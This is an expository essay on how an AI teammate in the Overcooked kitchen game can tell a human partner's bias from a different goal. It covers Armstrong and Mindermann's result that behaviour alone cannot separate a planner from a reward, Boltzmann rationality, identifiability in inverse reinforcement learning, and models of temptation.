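# Bias or a different goal? How an AI teammate explains a human partner's deviations

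## Why a partner departs from the best joint plan

Research on human-AI cooperation studies AI agents that share a task with a person. Designers usually give such an agent a score to maximise, such as the number of soups served or parcels delivered. Both partners earn this score together, so it is called the team reward, or task reward. The agent can work out from the rules of the task, at least roughly, which joint plan scores highest, but the person then departs from that plan.

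A deviation is behaviour that differs from what would maximise the team reward. It has two broad explanations, and often the same behaviour fits both. The person may be making a systematic mistake, which psychologists call a bias, or may want something that the team reward leaves out, in which case the behaviour is not a mistake.

Deviations matter more in cooperation than in competition. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrated this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the partner makes the best reply. The partner makes a different move, and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

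### Overcooked

Much of this research uses a simulated kitchen that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. A person and an AI agent each control a chef on a small grid of tiles. At each timestep, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, for example to pick up an onion or set down a dish. Once three onions are in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A chef then puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving area, and both players receive 20 points. They repeat this until time runs out.

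Carroll and colleagues describe an ordinary deviation in this kitchen. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the pair would be fastest if the person turned round for the onion and the agent delivered the soup. The person goes for a dish instead. An agent that assumes its partner will act optimally keeps heading for its own dishes, and the two fail to coordinate.

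Researchers still use the game. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants each played six episodes in one of two layouts from the original game. But the game has a known weakness as a test. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) paired agents that had trained separately and found that most of the drop in score came from agents landing in situations they had never practised, not from clashing strategies. In one layout the agents averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with each other; training from a wider range of starting situations raised the second figure to 140. So a bad score with a new partner may be due to the agent's training and not to the partner. However, both players see the whole kitchen, so the person is less likely to be acting on information the agent lacks.

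Experimenters normally tell players what to aim for. The instructions in *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that learn to coordinate during play, ask people to serve as many orders as they can before each level ends. But an instruction doesn't determine what a player wants or thinks will work. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) added a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the chefs can make onion soup or tomato soup. Each earns 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is always the better choice. Volunteers still differed in how much they leaned towards onions or tomatoes, even in a stage of the experiment where they were told to score as high as possible. Yu and colleagues treat a leaning towards tomatoes as a preference,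 but a player who misjudged how long the walk takes could make the same choices.

### Policies, planners and rewards

The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. A state describes the whole kitchen at one moment, including where the chefs stand, what they hold, and what each pot contains. An action is one of the six moves. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The team reward and the partner's reward are both reward functions. The partner's reward represents what the person wants, which may include things that the team reward omits.

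*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's policy as p(R), where R is the reward and p is the planner that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes everything about how well or badly the person pursues their ends, including every bias. A planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy form a compatible pair. A flawless planner with an unusual reward can produce the same policy as a faulty planner with an ordinary one, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observed behaviour alone is not enough to determine which pair is correct.

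Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward. It needs some assumption about the planner, and the common one is that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every available action a′. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the best action approaches 1.

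Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The paper derives it from axioms about how an agent should choose, which aren't evidence of how people do choose. The core axiom requires that the odds between two actions stay the same whatever other actions are available. This fails when options are near-copies of each other. For example, adding a second tomato dispenser right beside the first raises the probability the formula assigns to choosing tomatoes, even though nobody's taste has changed.

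One more quantity is regret, the value lost by not following the best policy:

Regret(π, R) = V(best policy for R, R) − V(π, R)

where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π earns on average when R is the reward. Regret always depends on whose reward goes into the formula. A policy can do badly by the team reward and perfectly well by the partner's.

### The partner who fetches tomatoes

In a kitchen like Distant Tomato, with invented scores, a round scores 10 if both chefs make onion soup. If both make tomato soup, it scores 6, because fetching tomatoes takes more walking. If one brings onions and the other tomatoes, the soup is mixed and scores 0. The best joint plan is to make onion soup, but the partner keeps fetching tomatoes.

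Explanation A is that the partner has a bias. They care only about the score but commit the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This would not show that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. In the kitchen, the partner underestimates how long trips to the far dispenser take, so they expect to make more tomato soups than a round allows and to earn 16 points from them. Their estimate for onions is correct.

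Explanation B is a different reward. The partner knows that the tomato plan scores 6. They value tomato soup itself at a further 10, perhaps because they dislike onions, which is the reason Yu and colleagues suggest. (Confusingly, those researchers call such a partner "biased", meaning that the person's reward differs from the game's. Here a bias is always an error.)

| Plan | Actual score | Score the partner expects, under A | Worth to the partner, under B |
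|---|---|---|---|
| Onion soup | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tomato soup | 6 | 16 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Mixed soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner treats each trip as a choice between the onion plan and the tomato plan, the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5 has them choose tomatoes about 95% of the time, using the values from either of the last two columns. For A, the formula uses the partner's estimate in place of the true value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does the same for people who are still learning which choices are rewarded, and assumes that their estimates approach the truth over time. In the running example the estimate stays at 16, though a real partner who watched the score for long enough would presumably start to doubt it.

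The tomato plan has a regret of 4 under both explanations when measured by the team reward. When measured by the partner's own reward, the regret is still 4 under A, since that partner wanted points and got fewer of them, but it is zero under B.

### Other reasons for fetching tomatoes

A and B are not the only candidates. At least four more could send the partner to the tomato dispenser:

- Random error: the partner means to fetch an onion and presses the wrong key.
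- Short-sighted planning: the partner grabs a tomato that happens to lie on the nearest counter, without thinking ahead to the long walk for the other two.
- A false belief about how the kitchen works: the partner thinks that a tomato soup pays double.
- An unfamiliar convention: the partner's usual teammates always open with tomatoes, so the partner fetches tomatoes and counts on the agent to do likewise.

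Random error is the easiest explanation to test when the partner keeps making the same deviation. If the partner knows the true scores, cares about nothing else, and has a β of 0.5, each trip goes to the tomatoes with probability 12%. Five such trips in a row then have a probability of about 1 in 40,000. With a β of 0.1, which describes a much sloppier partner, the probability is about 1 in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to supply this value, and a wrong setting can distort the reward they infer. In that paper's tests on small grid worlds, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality seemed better than overestimating it.

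People also repeat the same deviations, a pattern that independent errors do not explain. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice of route A as an independent error. When they tested a Boltzmann-rational model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in three layouts, it predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The model took the game's score as the players' reward, so its failure shows that the players deviated systematically from maximizing the score, but not whether they did so through error or preference.

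Short-sightedness is harder to dismiss, since it too is systematic. Shah and colleagues simulate it by reducing how far ahead the planner looks, and the resulting agent goes straight for a small nearby reward and overlooks a larger one further away. But a short-sighted partner should stop going for tomatoes once the counter is clear, and the partner in the example walks all the way to the dispenser.

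The false belief resembles explanation A, because in both cases the partner expects too much from tomatoes. But a planning fallacy is a forecasting habit that the person probably brings to other tasks too, whereas the belief about double pay is a single factual error that reading the rules would correct. The distinction is not sharp, and for some purposes it may not matter.

Unlike the other causes, a convention requires neither a planning mistake nor an unusual preference. If the partner has good reason to expect the agent to bring tomatoes, bringing tomatoes scores 6 and bringing onions scores 0, so a partner who cares only about points should bring tomatoes. Such conventions can be arbitrary, and the agent may be the one that has them. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained without human partners settled on one direction of travel around a ring-shaped kitchen, clockwise or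 counterclockwise, for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. To such an agent, a person walking the other way would appear to be deviating.

### Correction or accommodation

Some of what the agent should do is the same under A and B. As long as the partner is filling a pot with tomatoes, adding an onion makes the soup worthless, so the agent should stop adding onions. Yu and colleagues observed an agent that had trained only with onion-cooking partners spoil the tomato soup its partner was making in this way.

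How the agent should respond depends on which explanation it accepts. Under explanation A, the partner wants points but is wrong about how to get them, so the agent might show how long the last tomato soup took, or hand over an onion at the right moment. If this correction works, the score rises from 6 to 10 and the partner is better off by their own standards. Under explanation B, the partner has nothing to learn about the score, and the agent helps most by fetching tomatoes too, which gives the partner 16 instead of the 10 they would get from the onion plan. An agent that confuses the two explanations either overrides a considered choice or goes along with a mistake the partner would have wanted to know about.

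Researchers have used the same game to build agents around each explanation of a partner's deviations. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) consider people who perform poorly because of "cognitive biases or lack of information", and train an agent to steer them towards better play. In their opening example, a person making dinner with a robot starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are nearby, when plating the main course would be more efficient. The robot might put a plate within easy reach, or even block the way to the tomatoes. Yu and colleagues consider people with their own preferences, and train an agent to adapt to them. Each group chose its explanation before the agent had seen the partner do anything.

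## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from a different reward

In the running example, the two explanations predict the tomato trips equally well, so an agent cannot choose between them by comparing their predictions. The values in the Boltzmann formula are 16 and 10 under both explanations, so with β = 0.5 the probability of a tomato trip is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.953 in each case.

By Bayes' rule, each trip multiplies the agent's odds on A against B by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that trip under A divided by its probability under B. The ratio is 0.953 / 0.953 for a tomato trip and 0.047 / 0.047 for an onion trip, so it is always 1. An agent that starts 70% confident in A is still 70% confident after a thousand trips, even though by then it knows very precisely how often the partner fetches tomatoes.

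The size of the error doesn't matter. If the partner overestimated tomato soup by 5 points instead of 10, a taste for tomatoes worth 5 points would produce the same trips.

A second kitchen could help the agent tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that onions and tomatoes are now equally close to the pot and that both plans score 10. The partner has no long walk to misjudge, so explanation A predicts an even split. Under explanation B, tomato soup is worth 20 and onion soup 10, so the partner should choose tomatoes more than 99% of the time. A handful of trips would show which explanation is right. But this works only because explanation A attributes the partner's error to the long walk. Another partner might overrate tomato soup by 10 points in every kitchen, and the agent could not distinguish that error from a preference for tomato soup. The agent learns from the second kitchen only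 if it has already restricted the kinds of error it assumes people make.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann worked out what follows when the agent sets no such limits. They assume the agent knows exactly how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in states that have never come up. The agent can already predict every action, so more observation wouldn't help. They allow any planner and any reward with values between −1 and 1. Policies are deterministic here, so for this argument the partner always fetches tomatoes.

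Theorem 1 of the paper has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for any reward R. The second half is true by definition, since "can produce" means that some reward leads the planner to that policy. In the kitchen, the partner might want points, tomatoes, or for the team to score nothing. Each of these rewards produces the observed trips when combined with the planner "fetch tomatoes regardless". The observed trips therefore rule out no reward, and they rule out only the planners that could never produce them.

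A proof this short can feel like a trick, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it trivial. Its use is to show which piece of information is missing. To judge how well a reward R explains a policy π, a Bayesian agent has to compute

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) is the probability of each planner before the agent has seen anything, and without it the left-hand side has no value. The 0.953 above was a definite number only because explanations A and B each came with a planner attached. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

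### Three degenerate explanations

The paper then gives three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. They are "degenerate" in that anyone can construct them mechanically from the policy, without understanding the person.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | The partner, on this account | Regret by that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and fetches tomatoes anyway | None |
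| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly the moves they make | None |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | Dislikes every move they make, and always picks the one they dislike | 1 at every timestep |

All three pairs produce the partner's policy. For example, when the partner stands empty-handed in front of the tomato dispenser, that policy is to interact. The greedy pair's reward is 1 for interacting and 0 for the other five actions, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward, so it interacts. The anti-greedy pair's reward is −1 for interacting and 0 for the rest, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so it interacts too. The indifferent planner interacts whatever its reward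 is.

The greedy pair takes explanation B to its limit, where every keypress expresses a preference and none is a mistake. A hidden reward can explain any fixed policy. An agent that believed this pair would leave the partner alone. The anti-greedy pair takes explanation A to its limit, and an agent that believed it would try to stop the partner from doing whatever they were about to do. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the agent does matters to the partner. All three pairs fit the trips perfectly, so the agent can't use fit to choose among them.

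### Reversing the reward

The anti-greedy pair is implausible, but the same construction works on plausible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that applies p to the negative of the reward it is given, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So whenever a pair fits the policy, a pair with the opposite reward fits it too.

Negating the reward in explanation B turns the values of tomato, onion and mixed soup from 16, 10 and 0 into −16, −10 and 0. The matching planner is the Boltzmann formula with β = −0.5, which favours worse options. Since −0.5 · −16 equals 0.5 · 16, the partner still picks tomatoes over onions 95% of the time. But an agent that maximised the reversed reward would choose mixed soup, because its value of 0 is now the highest, even though it is the worst outcome for the partner under the original reward.

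Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she is relying on the odds and believes Bob probably doesn't have the tens. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, she is relying on his manner and believes he does. For this hand the two rewards are exact negatives, and Alice is rational under both, given the corresponding belief about Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann say that onlookers could probably find out which reward she has by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only because they already assume a great deal about how people pursue their aims.

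### How much the agent stands to lose

An agent that can't identify the reward might still hope to act safely, by choosing something that is tolerable under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy π that the agent follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

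Whatever the agent does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under the worst possible reward.

The reversed reward shows why. Suppose the agent can dictate the joint plan, and the partner wants either a high score or a low one. Measured by the score, onion soup has a regret of 0, tomato soup 4 and mixed soup 10. Measured by the negative of the score, the regrets are 10, 6 and 0. For each plan the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Tomato soup has the lowest maximum regret of the three, at 6. Tossing a coin between onion soup and mixed soup lowers the maximum expected regret to 5, which is the best the agent can do.

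This is a worst case, not a forecast. Almost any designer would say that the partner is very unlikely to want a low score, and an agent with that belief can reasonably make either onion soup or tomato soup. But the belief is a prior over rewards supplied by the designer, and the trips to the dispenser are equally consistent with the opposite belief.

Planning for the worst case makes more sense once something has narrowed the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest, and calculating that loss before deployment. With no limit on the planner, the feasible set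 contains every reward, and the bound above describes how badly even this cautious choice can turn out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Results of this kind usually go away once the learner prefers simple explanations. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward, even though such a planner looks contrived.

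They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Any pair that fits the policy also yields the policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward, and that takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair:

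- Indifferent: wrap the policy in a function that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero.
- Greedy: write a reward that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and add a loop that finds the highest reward.
- Anti-greedy: do the same with two minus signs.

The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum.

How close depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the correct account of human psychology and everything else takes a million characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its reversed version, lengthens the shortest program by at most a small constant c. They prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and any compatible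 pair and its reversed version are within c of each other (Proposition 8).

Both proofs are short because the definition of "reasonable" already contains most of what they need, and how much they establish depends on the size of c. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one. If the sensible explanation were the simplest and converting it into another added 20 bits, Occam's razor would favour the right answer. This possibility looks doubtful for reversed rewards, since code that searches for the lowest reward is about as short as code that searches for the highest. Proposition 7 alone can't rule it out for the degenerate pairs.

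Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They argue for this claim, Conjecture 9, but do not prove it. They call a pair sensible if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational, and they point out that defining this formally would probably solve the whole problem.

They argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In a well-known experiment, the amount people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. The sensible pair is therefore complex, but so is the policy, because it contains all the behaviour that anchoring causes.

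The conjecture depends on whether the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, and the evidence that it does comes from disagreement. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Even people's accounts of their own values shift with the order of the questions. If what counts as a mistake rather than a preference depends on who is judging and when, then the policy doesn't contain that distinction, and a program has to specify it separately. This seems to be the best argument for the conjecture. The paper also notes that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, but acknowledges that this is weaker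 evidence.

If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior does harm. Suppose a sensible pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, which is roughly a dozen characters of text. The prior odds against the sensible pair are then about 10³⁰ to 1, and no observation can change them because both pairs fit the policy perfectly.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. The greedy pair is slow because in every state it runs the whole policy once for each of the six actions, but a measure that also counts running time may not rule it out. An appendix to the paper sketches a faster version, in which the planner inspects the reward's code, recognises the policy inside it and runs it just once. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the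 reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

### Ambiguities that more evidence can remove

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward, but the older problems are much milder. Amin and Singh (2016) separate two of them in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change how an optimal person behaves. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experimental ambiguity arises when one environment is too limited to tell two different rewards apart. A partner who keeps walking to the far corner may want the tomatoes there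 or may like the corner itself, and moving the dispenser would reveal which. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely redesign what actions lead to needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward, up to such shifts and rescalings. The proof requires the person to act optimally in all of those environments.

Something similar holds for people who are Boltzmann-rational. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that is consistent with a given policy when β is known:

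R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that the action may lead to. The function v can be anything, and each choice of v gives a different reward that fits the same policy. In the kitchen the reward has six numbers per state, one for each action. The policy's six probabilities must add up to 1, so they fix only five of these numbers, and v(s) is the one left over. The reward is ambiguous because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the total. Cao and colleagues showed that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

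When β is also unknown, a change in β can offset a change in the scale of the reward. Doubling the partner's values to 32 and 20 and halving β to 0.25 leaves the probability of tomatoes at 95%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travellers' choices, lists this among the reasons why inferred rewards are not unique. If everything scales together, this does little harm because the partner's ranking of the soups stays the same. The ambiguity matters more when part of the reward has a fixed scale. Suppose the agent knows that one point on the scoreboard is worth exactly 1 to the partner, and wants to know how much value tomatoes add on top. An extra value of 10 with β = 0.5 fits the trips, but so does 7 with β = 1, or 16 with β = 0.25. If the game raised the payout for onion soup by 4 points, a partner with an extra value of 7 would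 come to prefer onions, while one with 16 would still prefer tomatoes. The agent could therefore use such an offer to distinguish between them, as long as the partner really is Boltzmann-rational.

None of these remedies reduces the ambiguity between bias and reward. If the state includes which kitchen the person is in, the policy in Theorem 1 can already cover their behaviour in every possible kitchen, and the same proof holds. Observing the person in more environments rules out rewards only once the agent has fixed a planner, or at least a narrow family of planners.

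Even the Boltzmann formula does not settle whether a deviation reflects a bias or a different reward. Economists have used an equivalent formula for decades, with a scale parameter σ in place of 1/β. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that in the economists' models people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because outsiders can't see some of what they value at that moment. On this reading, when the partner in explanation B makes one of the rare trips for onions, they wanted onions at that moment and lost nothing by going. If the randomness is error, they lost 6 points of value on the same trip. The trip has a probability of 0.047 under both readings.

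Applied researchers face the same difficulty with much messier data. Tran and colleagues describe a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter might be sensitive to price, have to drop a child at school by a deadline, have no car that day or not know about the road. The apparent detour might also come from a gap in the GPS record, or from congestion that other drivers caused. A flexible enough reward function can fit the detour in all six cases, and each cause would then look like a preference.

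### People judge each other's mistakes

In daily life, people seem to tell mistakes from unusual goals, although the theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate them. If a friend seasoning soup picks up the sugar instead of the salt, people usually assume the friend made a mistake rather than wanted sweet soup. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues observe that people can work out what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails, and they built a system to do the same. It models the person as a planner with limited foresight who plans for a while, acts and then plans again, so it can explain a failed attempt as a failure to plan far enough ahead.

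Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this and often agree with each other. They reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so the observers must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observation. Tan and colleagues built one such assumption into their system, that people's mistakes come from limited planning.

The reply seems right, but it is a little at odds with the argument for Conjecture 9, which depends on people disagreeing. The two are compatible if people make similar assumptions about easy cases and different ones about hard cases. Almost everyone would call the sugar a slip, while people disagree about the gambles. A partner who keeps fetching distant tomatoes may well be a hard case like the gambles, since a thoughtful onlooker could reasonably attribute the behaviour to a bias or a different goal.

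Another possible solution is to derive the planner from biology. Some psychologists treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, in the environments where human brains evolved. If that were true in enough detail, researchers could use it to identify plausible planners without having to judge what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this looks extremely hard to do. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly false.

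### Predicting without explaining

An agent may not need to explain its partner's deviations. Rawat and Rust note that imitation learning fits a person's decision rule directly to records of what the person did in each state, without assuming that the actions were good. This rule is enough for an agent to know when to keep onions out of the pot.

Predicting behaviour from past records is not enough in two situations. The first is a change in circumstances that the records don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely varied it, so past sales alone provide little evidence of what a tax cut would do. Economists instead used car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, and then simulated other tax rates. They had to assume that owners act rationally on those preferences. If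 many owners misjudge what a car will cost them to run, a method like this will treat the misjudgement as a preference.

The other situation is when the agent is supposed to do better than the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a 2015 essay on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". He assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nearly the same starting point Armstrong and Mindermann used two years later. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and very difficult even for simple decisions in a toy world.

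He argues that a more accurate model is normally a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows the agent to copy that person, mistakes included. To improve on the person, the agent needs to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard, and a model of the person's errors specifies this. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. In the kitchen, an agent that predicts the tomato trips perfectly still has no basis for deciding whether to hand the partner an onion.

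Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company. The Boltzmann model's failure in Laidlaw and Dragan's test is a reason to doubt that *Overcooked* counts as an exception, though the game might look narrow enough.

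### Normative assumptions

Separating bias from a different reward requires an assumption about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observation cannot supply it. They use the same framework to define when an agent overrides a person's preferences, and that definition also depends on which pair the agent accepts.

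Even a modest assumption of this kind can settle the kitchen example. Assuming that nobody values an ingredient at more than 3 points rules out explanation B, which requires a taste worth 10, while assuming that players forecast their own walking times correctly rules out explanation A. Both assumptions sound fairly reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to correct the partner, and the record of trips does not support one over the other.

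Standard methods also contain normative assumptions, often unlabelled. The β in the Boltzmann formula is one. Lazzati and Metelli list several ways of turning demonstrations into a constraint on the reward, and each assumes something about how good the demonstrator is. The demonstrator may be optimal, Boltzmann-rational with a stated amount of randomness, or within some margin t of the best possible value. Someone has to choose t, and the agent's diagnosis depends on that choice. In the kitchen, a partner who always fetches tomatoes has a regret of 4 by the team reward. If t is 4, "this partner only wants points" remains a candidate, but if t is 3, the agent rules it out and concludes that the partner must want something else.

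Some recent work makes the choice explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each has a declared limit on how far they fall short, which gives a set of possible rewards, and the method keeps only the rewards that appear in every set. Adding demonstrators can greatly reduce the number of rewards that remain. But if one declared limit is too strict, the method may discard the true reward.

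Assuming that people make only random errors is too strong, since it ignores systematic bias, and assuming only that the explanation is simple is too weak. Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions between these two will be enough to infer the rest from data, but they leave open what those assumptions are.

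## Assuming a particular bias, and the cost of assuming the wrong one

The most direct normative assumption names a specific bias. The designer writes down how people go wrong, and the agent looks for the reward that would produce the observed behaviour in someone who goes wrong in that way. In the running example this takes one line of arithmetic. With β = 0.5, a partner who chooses tomatoes 95% of the time must rate the tomato plan 6 points above the onion plan, although the game scores it 4 points below. An overestimate of the tomato plan, a taste for tomatoes, or some of each has to make up the difference:

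overestimate + taste = 10

If the designer assumes an overestimate of 10, the agent infers no taste for tomatoes and should correct the partner. If the designer assumes an overestimate of 3, the agent infers a taste worth 7. Tomato soup is then worth 13 to the partner, compared with 10 for onion soup, so the agent should fetch tomatoes too. The agent's best action changes when the assumed overestimate passes 6.

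Researchers have written models of this kind for many biases. Shah and colleagues list short-sightedness, occasional random lapses, sensitivity to risk, and wrong beliefs about what actions do.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation and people who hold false beliefs. Its examples include someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still infer the wrong values.

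Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + k · d)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Take k = 1 and count in days. A person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. If the same choice lies 30 days off, the $100 counts for $3.23 and the $110, a day later, for $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. An ordinary discount factor γ never produces this reversal, because a day's wait always costs the same proportion of the value.

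The formula does not determine how such a person plans, since that depends on whether they see the change of mind coming. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh rewards as they do now. A sophisticated planner knows that the future self will start counting delays from zero again. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

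where U(s, a) is the immediate reward and a′ is the action the person expects to take next. The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, and the sophisticated planner predicts it using a delay of 0. Both then choose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

In their example, Alice and Beth are walking to lunch, and both prefer a vegetarian café to donuts. There are two identical donut shops, one right beside the short route to the café. The table below uses invented distances and values, with k = 1.

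| Destination | Steps away | Full value | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near donut shop | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 4 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 24 | 3.4 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 24 | 2.7 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth its full 10 to her, while the café, still two steps away, is worth 24 / 3 = 8, so she eats the donut. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the other donut shop, which was closer. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 2.0 to her at the start, and takes the long route to avoid it.

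The agent has to infer Alice's preferences from her path. If it knows that k = 1, that a donut is worth 10, and that Alice is naive with very little random error, then the café must be worth more than 17.5 to her, or she would have gone straight to the near donut shop. The café must also be worth less than 30, or she would have kept walking to it instead of stopping for a donut. The agent concludes that she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut.

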